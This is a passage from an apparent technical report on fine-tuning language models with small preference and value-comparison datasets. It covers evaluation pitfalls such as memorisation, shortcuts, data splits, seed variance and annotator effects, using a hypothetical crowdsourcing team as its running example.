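The first two columns of results come from held-out statements and show that the models applied the new ratings to wording they hadn't seen. The last column comes from a test on real disputes from the Reddit forum that also supplied the Scruples anecdotes. Another model, GPT-4o, had judged which value was central to each dispute and which verdict someone with a low commitment to that value would give. The gain adds the drop in the old verdict's probability to the rise in the expected verdict's probability, so it counts most of the shift twice. Qwen3's gain of 11.4 per cent therefore corresponds to a shift of only about 6 percentage points.

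The researchers also had the models play 134 text-based adventure games that track how often a player seeks power or harms others. The scores are scaled so that a player who chooses at random gets 100. After training on a set of ratings in which power counted for little, Qwen3's power-seeking score fell from 128 to 102 and its harm score from 194 to 102, while its game score rose slightly. Llama's and Falcon's power-seeking scores hardly changed, and if anything rose.

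### A handful of choices from one person

A company might want its chatbot to adapt to each user after seeing a few of that user's choices. Most methods for this first train a model on a few choices from each of many people, so that it learns how to adapt. The model then takes a new person's choices as input. *Few-shot Steerable Alignment* (Kobalczyk, Fanconi and colleagues, 2024) does this with neural processes, a type of network that turns a small set of examples directly into predictions.

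The method needs very few labels from the new person but a great many from other people. Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *FSPO*, generated synthetic preferences for training because, they write, no large, high-quality public dataset of real users' preferences exists for the purpose. The invented team's 40 workers with 30 judgements each would be far too few to teach a model to adapt in this way.

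Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) argue in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* that plain choices are not enough for this kind of adaptation, however many there are. They analyse a single simplified transformer layer, which in effect averages a person's choices and multiplies the result by fixed numbers learned from earlier people. This works badly for a new person because choices record how much someone cares only in compressed form.

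For example, suppose each comparison differs by one unit of either safety or privacy, and count a choice for the feature as 1 and a choice against it as −1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the choices of someone who gives a feature a weight of w average tanh(w/2). If everyone in the training data had weights of 1, their average was 0.46, and the layer learned to multiply it by 2.16 to recover the weight of 1. Now suppose a new worker gives privacy a weight of 1 and safety a weight of 4. Her average for safety is 0.96, so the layer estimates a weight of 2.1 instead of 4. It will predict that she rejects a sensor that adds one unit of safety and removes three units of privacy, although she is more likely to accept it.

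Sun and colleagues' proof covers only the simplified layer, although they describe the obstacle as fundamental "even with expressive transformer architectures". The theorem shows a weakness in one way of reading the choices. If the Bradley-Terry model holds and the comparisons cover all the features, enough choices still contain the information needed to recover the weight of 4, and a method that can undo the compression, such as ordinary logistic regression, will recover it.

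The weakness may still matter in practice. The researchers trained a small version of GPT-2 to make these predictions for simulated people. It was 92.5 per cent accurate for people like those in training and 69.4 per cent accurate for a different kind of person. Adding response times raised the second figure to 87.5 per cent. Response times could help because people are thought to decide faster when they care more. In a standard psychological model, a person's average choice divided by their average response time is proportional to the difference between the value scores. The simulation generated its response times from that same model, which makes the result less impressive.

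They also used real data from 42 people who chose between pairs of foods. Given 16 choices by people unlike those in training, the model predicted other choices with 63.1 per cent accuracy, or 70.5 per cent with response times. With four choices, the figures were 58.1 and 60.5 per cent. The invented team stores the time taken for each judgement, so it could try using response times too. But its times will include reading several lines of text and, for some workers, interruptions.

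### Prompting, small layers and fine-tuning

The simplest way to use a few hundred labels is to put some of them in the prompt as worked examples, which leaves the model's weights (its adjustable numbers) unchanged. A team can also freeze the model and train only the small layer that produces the score. Full fine-tuning adjusts all or nearly all of the weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps the original weights and trains a pair of thin matrices for each of some of the model's large weight matrices, adding the pair's product to the large matrix. A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries, but at rank 8 the two thin matrices have only 65,536 in total.

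Mallen and Belrose compared prompting with low-rank fine-tuning in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*. They used Llama-3 8B with no training after pretraining and tested it on three yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a sentence is a sensible continuation of a description. They set a notional price of $1 for each correct label and 10 cents for each less reliable label from a small model. The table shows the best accuracy at each of three budgets.

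| Budget | Labels used | Examples in the prompt | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with two examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | Up to 170 cheap ones | 58% | 60% | 63% |
| $65 | Up to 650 cheap ones | 58% | 70% | 75% |
| $4,097 | Up to 4,097 correct ones | 58% | 87% | 88% |

With fewer than 200 labels, the differences between methods were within the random variation between runs. With several hundred, fine-tuning was clearly better, and adding two examples to the prompt helped with no real downside. The prompt examples worked about equally well whether or not their labels were reliable, presumably because they mainly show the model what the task is. Label quality mattered a lot for fine-tuning.

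Prompting would probably do better today. Current chat models follow a prompt far more reliably than Llama-3 8B, which had no training in following instructions. A team should test a carefully prompted version of its own model before buying labels.

Larger models also need fewer examples. Mallen and Belrose fine-tuned three models on MMLU, an exam covering dozens of subjects. Up to 1,024 correct examples did not reliably bring out the knowledge in Llama-3 8B, but 256 brought out most of the knowledge in the 70B version. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini reached 92 per cent after ten examples. That comparison isn't quite fair, because GPT-4o-mini had already been trained as an assistant and kept its existing output layer, while the Llama models had to learn a new one.

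The evidence for training only a small layer comes from larger datasets, such as Pukdee and colleagues' samples of 10,000 pairs. With 320 comparisons, the team would need to add a penalty that keeps the layer's weights small.

Researchers who adjusted all or nearly all of a model's weights usually limited how much training could change it. Mazeika and colleagues did not train the output layer, and they penalised changes in the model's internal state when it read ordinary text. Solaiman and Dennison reduced the size of each training step to one thirtieth of the default. Their fine-tuned GPT-3 stayed within about one percentage point of the original on most tests of general ability.

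The data in these experiments were too different to show whether low-rank or full fine-tuning is better for a few hundred value comparisons. Low-rank fine-tuning is a sensible default for the invented team because it uses fewer computing resources and leaves the original weights intact, so the team can compare the model with and without the added weights.

### Bringing out judgements or adding new ones

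Suppose fine-tuning raises the invented model's accuracy from 70 to 80 per cent. It might have given the model new values or only brought out judgements the model could already make. Researchers describe fine-tuning in both ways. Mallen and Belrose call it elicitation and ask how cheaply a team can draw out a model's existing knowledge. Mazeika and colleagues write of rewriting the model's utilities, their term for its value scores.

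If training mostly brings out judgements the model already has, its judgements on anything the workers weren't asked about will come from pretraining. The choice of base model then matters at least as much as the number of comparisons. If training adds new values, the team should expect them to be reliable only on topics close to those covered by the comparisons it paid for.

The small size of the datasets suggests that training mostly elicits values the model has already learned. A label with two possible answers carries at most one bit of information, so 320 labels carry at most 40 bytes, about as much as a short line of text. That is too little to describe a system of values, but plenty to pick out one of the many ways of judging that a model has learned from books and websites. Solaiman and Dennison got improvements in eight sensitive categories from 80 answers, only ten of which dealt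 with sensitive subjects directly, so GPT-3 must have already learned much of what the improvements required.

There is also direct evidence that models represent value before anyone trains them on a particular set of comparisons. Mazeika and colleagues gave language models one outcome at a time and trained a linear layer to turn the models' internal features into value scores that predicted the models' own choices. The predictions were better for larger models. Many of the models tested were chat models, though, so some of those values may have come from earlier fine-tuning.

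Picking out a way of judging that the model already had still seems to change its values in every sense that matters. If a model used to put safety first and now puts privacy first, its users are dealing with different values, even if it could always have imitated a privacy campaigner. The dispute is therefore partly about words, though some testable differences remain.

If a good prompt gets the same judgements from the base model, fine-tuning didn't need to add them. In the citizen assembly experiment, this is almost guaranteed, because every label was a prompted model's answer. Fine-tuning made the smaller Llama give by default the judgements that a prompt could already get from a larger Llama. GPT-4o-mini's exam results also suggest that fine-tuning brought out what the model already knew, since ten examples can't teach dozens of subjects, but those results concern facts rather than value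 judgements. The 58 per cent that Llama-3 8B reached with prompting is only weak evidence that fine-tuning added something new, because a clumsy prompt can fail to bring out what a model knows. Solaiman and Dennison left open whether putting their examples in the prompt would have worked as well as fine-tuning.

The invented team can easily run this test by giving the base model the workers' instructions and 16 of the training comparisons, followed by the 80 held-out questions. If the prompted model gets about 64 right, as the fine-tuned one does, the team has little reason to think fine-tuning added anything.

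Labels that contradict the model's earlier view are a harder test for elicitation. The best evidence comes from Nie and colleagues, who trained models to give values low ratings regardless of the models' earlier ratings. They also trained a control version on the model's own ratings, so the change in moral judgements and game play didn't come merely from practice at answering surveys. Ratings fell by about 2 points on statements the models hadn't seen. A few dozen statements, repeated in many wordings, can therefore override a model's earlier ratings. Some ratings barely changed, however, such as Falcon's average for interpersonal conformity, which fell by only 0.02 points.

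All the labels for a chosen value pointed the same way in that experiment. Crowd workers' answers are more mixed, and scattered contradictions may have much less effect. Burns and colleagues (2023), whose work Mallen and Belrose build on, found that a strong model fine-tuned on unreliable labels for factual questions often ends up more accurate than the labels. It keeps its own answer where the labels look like mistakes. This is welcome for facts, but with values the model could treat an unusual, sincere judgement about privacy as noise.

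The base model's answers differ from 24 of the 80 held-out labels, and fine-tuning changes at least 8 of those answers to match. The team should check how confident the base model was in the answers that changed. If it gave the two outcomes nearly equal probability, a small shift was enough to change the answer. If it gave the other outcome a much higher probability, the comparisons had a large effect. The team could also copy the control and train a second version on the base model's own answers to the 320 training comparisons. Any improvement in that version can't have come from the workers' values.

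Tests on other topics and on behaviour show how far a change extends beyond the training questions. After training on the simulated citizens' answers, the Llama model was less politically biased in a separate analysis, but in open-ended questions it picked the outcome it valued most only 30.0 per cent of the time, down from 36.6 per cent. Nie and colleagues found clear transfer to moral disputes and games in Qwen3, a little in Llama and almost none in Falcon, although all three models' survey answers had changed by similar amounts. After training against personal security, Falcon rated it 2.23 points lower, yet its verdicts on disputes about it moved 6.4 per cent in the opposite direction.

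Some of the failures seem to come from a mismatch between the training examples and the test. The training statements about interpersonal conformity mostly concerned manners, such as saying please and thank you, while the disputes filed under that value were about family conflicts and personal boundaries. The statements about dependability concerned keeping promises and being there for friends, which people on the forum do argue about. Training on them shifted the verdicts of all three models in the expected direction.

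The invented team's 80 held-out comparisons have the same form as its training data, so they don't test whether training changed the model's behaviour on other tasks. The team could test this by describing the frail man of 85 to the model and asking it to write to his daughter about what to install in his flat. If the fine-tuned model prefers privacy in the comparisons but still recommends the sensor without mentioning his privacy, the training has changed little beyond its answers to one kind of question.

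## Memorised pairs, shortcuts and ignored contexts

A model can match nearly all of the workers' answers without learning anything about what they value. It may have memorised the comparisons, learned that longer descriptions tend to win, or learned one answer for each pair of outcomes regardless of context. All of these lower the training loss, and some also raise the score on the held-out set.

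### How a model fits mistaken labels

Even a small part of the model can memorise all of the invented team's labels. The 80 training contexts have four outcomes each, so there are 320 descriptions to score. A final linear layer on top of Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 weights. Because there are more weights than descriptions, some choice of weights will almost always produce any set of scores we choose. The layer can therefore reproduce any set of labels except circular ones, even if they were assigned by coin toss.

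If each judgement matches the majority view with probability 0.8, about 33 of the 320 training labels are wrong. The model learns these last. Suppose that after some training it gives a probability of 0.95 to each correct label and 0.1 to each wrong one. Labels with lower probabilities affect training more, so the 287 correct labels have a total effect of about 14 and the 33 wrong ones about 30. From then on, training mostly teaches the model to reproduce the wrong labels.

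The usual symptom of memorisation is a training loss that keeps falling while the validation loss, measured on examples left out of training, falls and then rises. *Knowledge Distillation from Large Reasoning Models to Compact Student Models* (2026) shows this for low-rank fine-tuning on a few hundred maths problems. The training loss fell from 0.476 at step 10 to 0.004 at step 1,000. The validation loss fell from an initial 0.928 to a low of 0.374 at step 200, then rose to 0.826 by step 1,000. Those examples were written solutions, which contain far more to memorise than a two-way choice, so the turning point for comparisons could come much earlier or later.

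Validation loss can rise while accuracy stays the same, because the model becomes far too confident in its wrong answers. If a model gets 80 per cent of comparisons right and every score difference is 1 in size, its average loss is 0.51. If training stretches all the differences to 5, it still gets 80 per cent right, but its loss rises to 1.01, which is worse than the 0.69 it would get by giving both options in every pair the same score.

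Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measured memorisation pair by pair. They used PRISM, a set of 57,900 pairs from people's conversations with 21 chatbots, and 137,000 English pairs from Community Alignment. On each dataset they trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model 25 times, including each pair in 20 of the training sets and leaving it out of five. A pair's counterfactual memorisation is

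(average probability of the recorded answer with the pair in training) − (average probability without it).

An obvious comparison might score 0.98 − 0.95 = 0.03, and a mislabelled one 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. High scores were rare, because the models got most pairs right either way.

The pairs that people felt most strongly about were among those the models memorised most. When a person's ratings of two replies were far apart, the models performed much better on pairs in the training data, but the gap made little difference on unseen pairs. Verhoeven and colleagues call this a misallocation, since an ideal model would work out the obvious cases from general rules and memorise only the hard exceptions. The PRISM result may be partly due to the training objective, which used the ratings. But the pattern also appeared with Community Alignment, whose objective used no such ratings.

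They deliberately trained for three passes through the data to study memorisation, but their validation loss and accuracy were best after one pass, and longer runs did substantially worse. This result supports the common practice of training reward models for one pass, but that practice comes from datasets with tens of thousands of pairs. One pass through 320 comparisons in batches of 16 makes only 20 updates, which may be too few for the model to learn anything. A small team is better off using validation loss to choose the number of passes.

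### Stopping early and changing less

Early stopping means saving the model at regular intervals and keeping the version with the lowest validation loss. The invented team could set aside 16 of its training contexts for this, as for the learning curve, which would give it 64 validation comparisons. With so few comparisons, loss is a better guide than accuracy because it also reflects how close each wrong answer was.

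Low-rank updates reduce memorisation in large datasets. *Why LoRA Resists Label Noise* (2026) describes an experiment on classifying news articles in which researchers corrupted up to 60 per cent of the labels and trained for 50 passes. Updates of rank 2 and 4 could not fit all the corrupted labels. Updates of rank 32 and 64 fitted nearly all the labels even when 40 per cent were corrupted.

The theorem behind this result, however, does not rule out memorisation in a project this small. A rank-r update to a matrix with d rows and k columns has r(d + k − r) free numbers, and it is unable to fit arbitrary labels only when the examples greatly outnumber those free numbers. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, a rank-1 update has 8,191 free numbers, 26 times the team's number of training comparisons. The team would normally update many matrices at once, which adds more free numbers.

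A low rank may still help in practice. According to Verhoeven and colleagues' summary of earlier studies, models with low-rank or similar updates memorise less than fully fine-tuned ones that perform equally well. In *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025), memorisation rose with rank and levelled off at a rank of around 50. *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025) recommends a moderate scaling factor for the update and moderate dropout (switching off a random part of the network at each training step). Both papers are about whether an outsider could detect or extract training text, so they are only indirect evidence about value judgements.

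Weight decay, another common form of regularisation, shrinks the trained weights slightly at every step. With a low-rank update, this pulls the model back towards the base model, because a zero update leaves the base model unchanged. Training on vote shares instead of majority labels also helps, because it limits how far apart the scores move when workers disagree.

### When the test repeats the training data

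If the team had shuffled its 400 comparisons and held out 80 at random, instead of holding out 20 whole contexts, more than 99 per cent of the held-out comparisons would have had at least one other comparison from the same context in the training data. The comparisons in each context form a ring, so the answers to some give clues about the others. If workers prefer A to B, B to C and C to D, they presumably prefer A to D. Even one answer helps, because an outcome that workers prefer to one alternative will probably be preferred to the next.

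A lookup table of memorised answers could use these clues without understanding fires or alarms. If workers' answers are consistent and every ranking of the four outcomes is equally likely, the best guess from all three neighbours is right 75 per cent of the time. Because some neighbours would themselves be in the held-out set, the table would get about 70 per cent right, or 56 of 80, the same as the base model. On 20 contexts it had never seen, the table would get about 40 right.

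Splitting by context removes these clues but lets the same outcomes appear on both sides. If a loud alarm features in 30 training contexts, the model can learn a general score for alarms and apply it in the 31st. Mazeika and colleagues' high accuracy was also on familiar outcomes. Splitting by outcome keeps the test outcomes out of training. The test needs new contexts if the model will judge familiar devices in new circumstances, and new outcomes if it will judge new devices.

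Testing on new contexts and new outcomes at once takes planning. If outcomes recur freely across contexts and the team holds out a fifth of each, it can expect only 0.8 per cent of comparisons (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2), or about three out of 400, to have a new context and two new outcomes. The team should instead write its outcomes in families, such as alarms, medicines and travel plans, give each family its own contexts, and hold out whole families.

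Reversal pairs can distort the test in the opposite direction. If the fire is in the training set and the ordinary night is in the held-out set, a model that memorised "the alarm is better" will get the held-out question wrong, so its score will be too low. Both contexts of a reversal pair should stay on the same side of the split, as should paraphrases and contexts written from the same template. Overlap between training and test items can inflate scores. Verhoeven and colleagues report that scores on *RewardBench 2* (2025), a test for reward models, fell markedly when its makers removed prompts resembling those in common training sets. In their own main experiment, Verhoeven and colleagues split the data by person, since people's tastes can leak too.

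### The best of twenty runs

Using the held-out set to choose between models is another way of overfitting to it. Suppose the team tries 20 configurations that differ in learning rate, rank and number of passes, and each has a true accuracy of 70 per cent. On 80 comparisons, a configuration's score varies by chance with a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 80) ≈ 5.1 percentage points. If the configurations' errors are independent, the best of the 20 will on average get about 63 right, or 79 per cent, and there is a 46 per cent chance that at least one will get 64 or more. The invented team's whole improvement, from 56 to 64, could therefore come from reporting the best of 20 attempts, even if none of them improved the model's true accuracy.

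Real configurations share errors because they start from the same base model and train on the same labels. If any two of them give the same answer on 90 per cent of the comparisons, the expected best score falls to about 75 per cent, of which five points are still due to luck.

The remedy is to choose the configuration on validation comparisons and use the held-out set once, on the winner. The held-out score then avoids the upward bias that selection gives the winner's validation score. With only 64 validation comparisons, the choice will be rather arbitrary. The team can improve it with cross-validation, dividing the 80 training contexts into five groups, training five times with a different group left out each time, and pooling the results, so that every training comparison is used once for validation.

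Published results on small training sets can depend on much better tuning than a team with that little data could do. In their smallest runs, Pukdee and colleagues used 16 times as many comparisons to choose the settings as to train the model. At that ratio, the invented team would need 5,120 validation comparisons, and a team that had that many would train on most of them.

Runs with the same settings but different random seeds also give different results. The seed sets the starting values of any new weights, the order of the examples and the pattern of dropout. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large with five seeds on each of 13 language tasks. The task closest to a value comparison is COPA, in which the model picks the more plausible of two causes or effects. COPA has 400 training examples, and the researchers tested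 on 100. Average accuracy was 73.2 per cent, with a standard deviation of 12.8 points between seeds. Two runs gave the same answer on only 67.6 per cent of the questions, compared with the 61 per cent expected from two unrelated models with that average accuracy.

A spread that wide probably means some runs failed outright and ended near chance. Small datasets don't always cause this. On a task with only 250 training examples, accuracy averaged 98.8 per cent and varied by 1.1 points. Results can also vary between runs for models newer than RoBERTa. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that a one-billion-parameter Llama model, fine-tuned on the same data with the same settings, got a harmfulness score of 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed.

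The invented team should fix perhaps five seeds in advance and report the average and the range. Picking the best seed amounts to picking the best of several runs, and it seems easy to do without noticing. Zhou and colleagues mention a review of 85 language-processing papers that found potentially risky uses of seeds in more than half.

### Length, position and cheerful wording

Some features of the text predict the better outcome without making it better. A small dataset has many of these by chance. Suppose that 100 phrases are unrelated to value, and that each appears in 20 training comparisons, always in only one of the two outcomes. About four of the phrases will still be on the winning side, or on the losing side, at least 15 times out of 20. A model that relies on them will do better on the training set but not on the held-out set.

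Other shortcuts come from the way the team wrote its data, so they work on the held-out set too. If writers describe the sensible outcome in more detail, the longer description will usually win. Verhoeven and colleagues found that their models tended to favour longer and more complex replies on unseen pairs. When the simpler reply had won, the models tended to get the pair right only after training on it. In PRISM, the pairs they memorised most often had very short winners, sometimes a single word. These associations don't prove what the models were computing, but they fit many earlier findings about length.

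Models can also use who wrote the text as a shortcut. In PRISM, the best predictor of memorisation was which chatbots had written the two replies. The models learned to recognise the style of popular chatbots, and did badly on unseen pairs in which an unpopular one had won. *RewardBench 2* found that reward models slightly favour text from their own base model. If a language model writes some of the team's outcomes and people write the rest, both outcomes in a comparison should have the same kind of author.

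Cheerful wording is a particularly important shortcut to check for in value judgements. In a house fire, "the alarm shrieks and the children wake up crying" is better than "everyone sleeps on peacefully", but a model that counts pleasant words will choose the second. The team can deliberately include pairs like this. It can also calculate how many held-out comparisons two simple rules would get right: always choosing the longer outcome, and always choosing the one with more positive words. If either rule gets 60 of 80 right, the fine-tuned model's 64 isn't impressive.

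The order of the outcomes can influence a model that reads both in one prompt, but not a model that scores them one at a time. Lambert reproduces a widely used judging prompt with instructions to disregard the order and length of the answers. Such instructions may not work, so the team should ask every question in both orders and average the two results.

### What a model can score without the context

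Ignoring the condition is a shortcut specific to conditional comparisons. Suppose 80 per cent of the held-out comparisons have the answer that holds in almost every context, and the rest are exceptions. A model that has learned the usual answers and ignores the context will get 80 per cent right, as the invented team's fine-tuned model does.

A context-blind baseline directly measures how much the context contributes to the model's score. The team deletes the context from every comparison, trains a second model in the same way, and tests it without contexts too. Only the difference between the two models' scores can be due to the context. If the baseline gets 62 of 80 and the full model gets 64, the contexts have contributed almost nothing to the score.

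Reversal pairs are a sharper test. A context-blind model gives the same answer in both contexts, so its accuracy is 50 per cent and it never gets both answers in a pair right. The share of pairs with both answers right also distinguishes ignoring the context from guessing, which accuracy can't do. The table shows what to expect from 20 reversal pairs with perfect labels.

| Model | Comparisons right (of 40) | Whole pairs right (of 20) |
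|---|---|---|
| Ignores the context | 20 | 0 |
| Guesses at random | 20 | 5 |
| Reads the context, with independent errors on a fifth of comparisons | 32 | 13 |
| Always right | 40 | 20 |

With labels that are 90 per cent accurate, even a perfect model would match both labels in only about 80 per cent of pairs.

An overall score can hide the difference completely. Suppose 16 of the invented team's 80 held-out comparisons form eight reversal pairs. One fine-tuned model might get 56 of the 64 ordinary comparisons right and one comparison in each reversal pair, for a total of 64. Another might get 50 ordinary comparisons right and 14 of the 16 in reversal pairs, also for a total of 64. The first model has learned what people generally like, but only the second has learned how their preferences depend on context, which is what the team wanted.

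### How well models use a stated context

Current chat models often detect a context but don't adjust their answers to it. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tested eight models on 1,227 pairs of situations. Both prompts in a pair state the same lasting user preference and make the same request, but the preference should guide the answer in only one of the two situations. For example, one user drinks only hand-poured single-origin coffee and asks what to order at a market counter. She can pay for it in the first situation, but in the second the credit on her wristband covers only the self-service urn.

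When the models chose among four written replies, Claude Opus 5 did best, choosing suitable replies in both situations for 66.4 per cent of pairs. Six others scored between 54 and 60 per cent, and Grok 4.6 scored 23.6 per cent. Random choice would score 12.5 per cent. When the models wrote their own answers, both answers were suitable in only 3.6 to 18.3 per cent of pairs. In 71 to 92 per cent of pairs, the models followed the preference both times. Claude Opus 5 chose the urn coffee from the list of replies, but when it wrote its own answer it told the user to skip the urn and go to another shop.

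A stricter prompt, which distinguished whether a preference was true from whether it applied, raised GPT-6 Astra's success with written answers only from 17.9 to 26.8 per cent. Lu and colleagues did no fine-tuning, and another language model judged the written answers, so the exact figures are open to question. But the gap between choosing and writing is too large to dismiss. The invented team's held-out test consists entirely of choices, so a good score on it may not carry over to written answers.

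Fine-tuning doesn't necessarily fix the problem. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, trained small reward models to predict a user's choice from four of that user's past choices, which served as the context. They then swapped the winner and loser in each past choice, so that the context described somebody with the opposite taste. Only 14.05 per cent of the previously correct predictions changed.

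The models did respond to the past choices. On one dataset, adding them to the input raised training accuracy from 48 to 97 per cent for one model and from 50 to 99.8 per cent for another, but test accuracy was 53 and 52 per cent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models relied on cues such as which earlier questions appeared. The past choices may have helped the models to recognise each training item and recall its answer. A team that compared only training accuracy with and without the past choices would have wrongly concluded that its model used them well.

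An instruction to pay attention to which replies the user had preferred gave mixed results. It raised the share of changed predictions from 6.8 to 9.0 per cent on one dataset and lowered it from 20.8 to 8.2 per cent on another. Wang and colleagues' own method converts each past choice into a change in the model's weights W:

W ← W + η v (k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ,

where k⁺ and k⁻ are the model's internal representations of the preferred and rejected replies, v is a direction linked to higher scores, and η sets the size of the step. Swapping winner and loser reverses the sign of the change, so the past choices have to matter. The share of changed predictions rose to 77.81 per cent, and test accuracy on the dataset above rose to about 75 per cent. It can't reach 100 per cent because the model has a leaning of its own before it sees any past choices, and a weak signal won't overturn it.

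Models also do worse when the context contradicts their default preference. *Omni-Reward* (2025) sorted test items by whether the answer a model preferred without any criterion was also the right answer under the stated criterion. Where the two differed, accuracy was 26 per cent lower for GPT-4o-mini and 19 per cent lower for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Those are older models, but a team trying to correct a model's values will work mostly with conflicts of this kind.

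The most encouraging result is from 2024, when Pitis and colleagues fine-tuned a reward model on reversal pairs. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo wrote the dataset, which contains more than 20,000 comparisons in pairs like the one about pineapple on pizza. Without the context, every model they tested scored close to 50 per cent, as the design requires. With the context, a seven-billion-parameter reward model got 86.7 per cent right when the context was a criterion and 74.9 per cent when it was a scenario. Fine-tuning raised these scores to 98.5 and 96.2 per cent, above GPT-4 Turbo's 90.1 and 74.8.

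The test shared no prompts with the training data, but the same model had written both, using a process designed to make the right answer clear. The improvement on a dataset by other researchers, from 67.9 to 78.7 per cent, is the fairer measure of what fine-tuning added. That improvement took about 34,000 training examples, not all of them reversal pairs, so it gives no reason to expect the same from 320 comparisons.

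Pitis and colleagues also found that a dataset can include contexts without testing whether models use them. On Preference Bench, which supplies a criterion for every comparison, models scored between 80 and 95 per cent with the criteria removed, and restoring them changed no model's score by more than about two points. They then replaced the criteria with an instruction to prefer bad replies. An eight-billion-parameter Llama chat model still agreed with the original labels 86.5 per cent of the time, compared with 88.3 per cent when it had no criterion.

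The same method works on a small budget. The invented team can change the one fact that matters in each of ten held-out contexts, such as whether the kitchen is on fire, and ask workers to judge the new versions. Three judgements on each of 40 new comparisons would cost $15.

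## Workers in the dataset and people outside it

The invented team's fine-tuned model agrees with 64 of the 80 held-out labels, and all of those labels come from the 40 workers whose other answers it trained on. The team held out contexts, not people, so the average worker gave 24 training judgements and 6 held-out ones. Shuffling the comparisons and holding out 80 at random would also have left all the workers on both sides. A reader could take the resulting 80 per cent as an estimate of how well the model predicts the judgements of any of these groups:

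- the same 40 workers, answering new comparisons
- new workers from the same platform
- people the platform doesn't reach, such as the frail man of 85 in the sensor question

The accuracy estimate applies only to the same 40 workers. To measure accuracy for new workers, the team needs a worker-disjoint split, in which no worker contributes to both the training and held-out sets. To measure it for people outside the platform, the team has to collect comparisons from some of them.

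Accuracy may stay high across all three groups on some questions, since nearly everyone wants an alarm to sound in a fire. But Ziegler and colleagues call it "perilous" to judge a model with the same workforce that trained it, because training rewards the model for exploiting quirks in how those people label. Their summariser, which copied whole sentences, would easily have passed a test judged by the workers who trained it.

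### Learning the worker instead of the task

Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, studied three datasets of questions and sentences written by crowd workers. A few workers had written most of the text. In OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, one of the 84 workers wrote 24 per cent of the examples.

They fine-tuned BERT with and without a code identifying each example's writer. The code raised accuracy from 52.2 to 56.4 per cent on OpenBookQA, from 53.6 to 55.3 per cent on CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) and from 82.9 to 84.5 per cent on MNLI (whether one sentence follows from another). The CommonsenseQA gain could easily be due to chance (p = 0.12). BERT could also learn to recognise some writers from their text alone, with F1 scores between 0.76 and 0.91 for the five most active CommonsenseQA writers but below 0.5 for the five most active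 MNLI writers.

Geva and colleagues then held out all the examples written by five less active workers at a time, and compared accuracy on them with accuracy on a random split of the same size. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower for all five groups of workers. On CommonsenseQA, the change ranged from a loss of 9.5 points to a gain of 6.5, and on MNLI from a loss of 4.6 to a gain of 2.5. The OpenBookQA test sets had only about 45 to 130 questions each, so the individual figures are rough, but large drops in all five groups are unlikely to be due to chance.

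Some workers may simply write harder questions. To check this, the researchers held out one very active worker at a time, then moved 10 to 30 per cent of that worker's examples into the training set without changing the set's size. On OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy on the worker's remaining examples rose by 10 to 20 points, so those examples weren't inherently difficult. On MNLI, which has about 400,000 examples from 380 people, accuracy hardly changed.

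Those workers wrote the text, but the invented team's workers only click, so the writing habits in the team's data are those of its own staff. If one employee wrote all 100 contexts, the model could learn her habits, and splitting the data by crowd worker would not reveal it. Two or more people should write the contexts so that the team can hold out one writer's work as a separate check.

Workers' tastes can still get into the model. Its input doesn't identify the worker, so it can learn one worker's taste only where that taste correlates with something in the text. Suppose the platform releases all the medical contexts late one evening, and a few workers who care a lot about privacy answer most of them. The model learns to favour privacy in medical contexts, and testing it on held-out medical contexts doesn't reveal the bias because the same workers judged those too. Assigning comparisons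 to workers at random prevents this bias.

Very active workers make the problem worse. Suppose two people answer all 400 comparisons and the other 38 share the remaining 400 judgements. With the earlier probability of 0.8, the two agree 68 per cent of the time and so settle about 272 of the 400 labels between them. A common way to express this is the effective number of workers, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of their shares of the judgements. Here it is

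1 / (2 × (1/3)² + 38 × (1/114)²) ≈ 4.4.

The team would have paid 40 people and collected roughly the range of opinion of four or five.

### What happens with new workers

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports the best-known test with new workers. About 40 contractors, as many as in the invented project, compared replies from InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions. The researchers divided the contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four groups and tested the models on the fifth, and repeated this for each group. The reward models predicted the choices of the contractors they had trained on 72.4 per cent of the time (± 0.4) and those of the held-out contractors 69.6 per cent of the time (± 0.9).

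The loss of 2.8 points is small, equal to about two of the invented team's 80 held-out comparisons, which is far too few for the team to notice. The training labellers agreed with each other 72.6 per cent of the time, so the reward models predicted a training labeller's choices about as well as another training labeller would have.

The loss is probably larger elsewhere, because the researchers selected these contractors partly for agreeing with them, gave them detailed instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Workers who give their own opinions about privacy have much more room to differ. Ouyang and colleagues also hired a separate set of labellers without the screening test, and they preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the training labellers did. But that comparison was fairly easy, because InstructGPT was much better than GPT-3 at doing what people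 asked. The new labellers also came from the same two vendors, so the result is little evidence about people those vendors don't reach.

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested whether information about new workers helps predict their answers. They combined five datasets in which 2,614 people had rated texts for qualities such as politeness, offensiveness and safety. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to predict each person's ratings from the text alone, or from the text plus the person's demographics (age, gender, race and education), a code identifying the person, or both.

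When the same people appeared in training and testing, demographic details improved the predictions a little and the personal code improved them much more. With new people, any improvement over the text alone was negligible. The code couldn't have helped, since the model had never seen the new people's codes, but the demographic details could have. Further analysis suggested why they didn't. In the first test, they had helped mainly with people who had an unusual combination of characteristics, which the model could use as a personal code.

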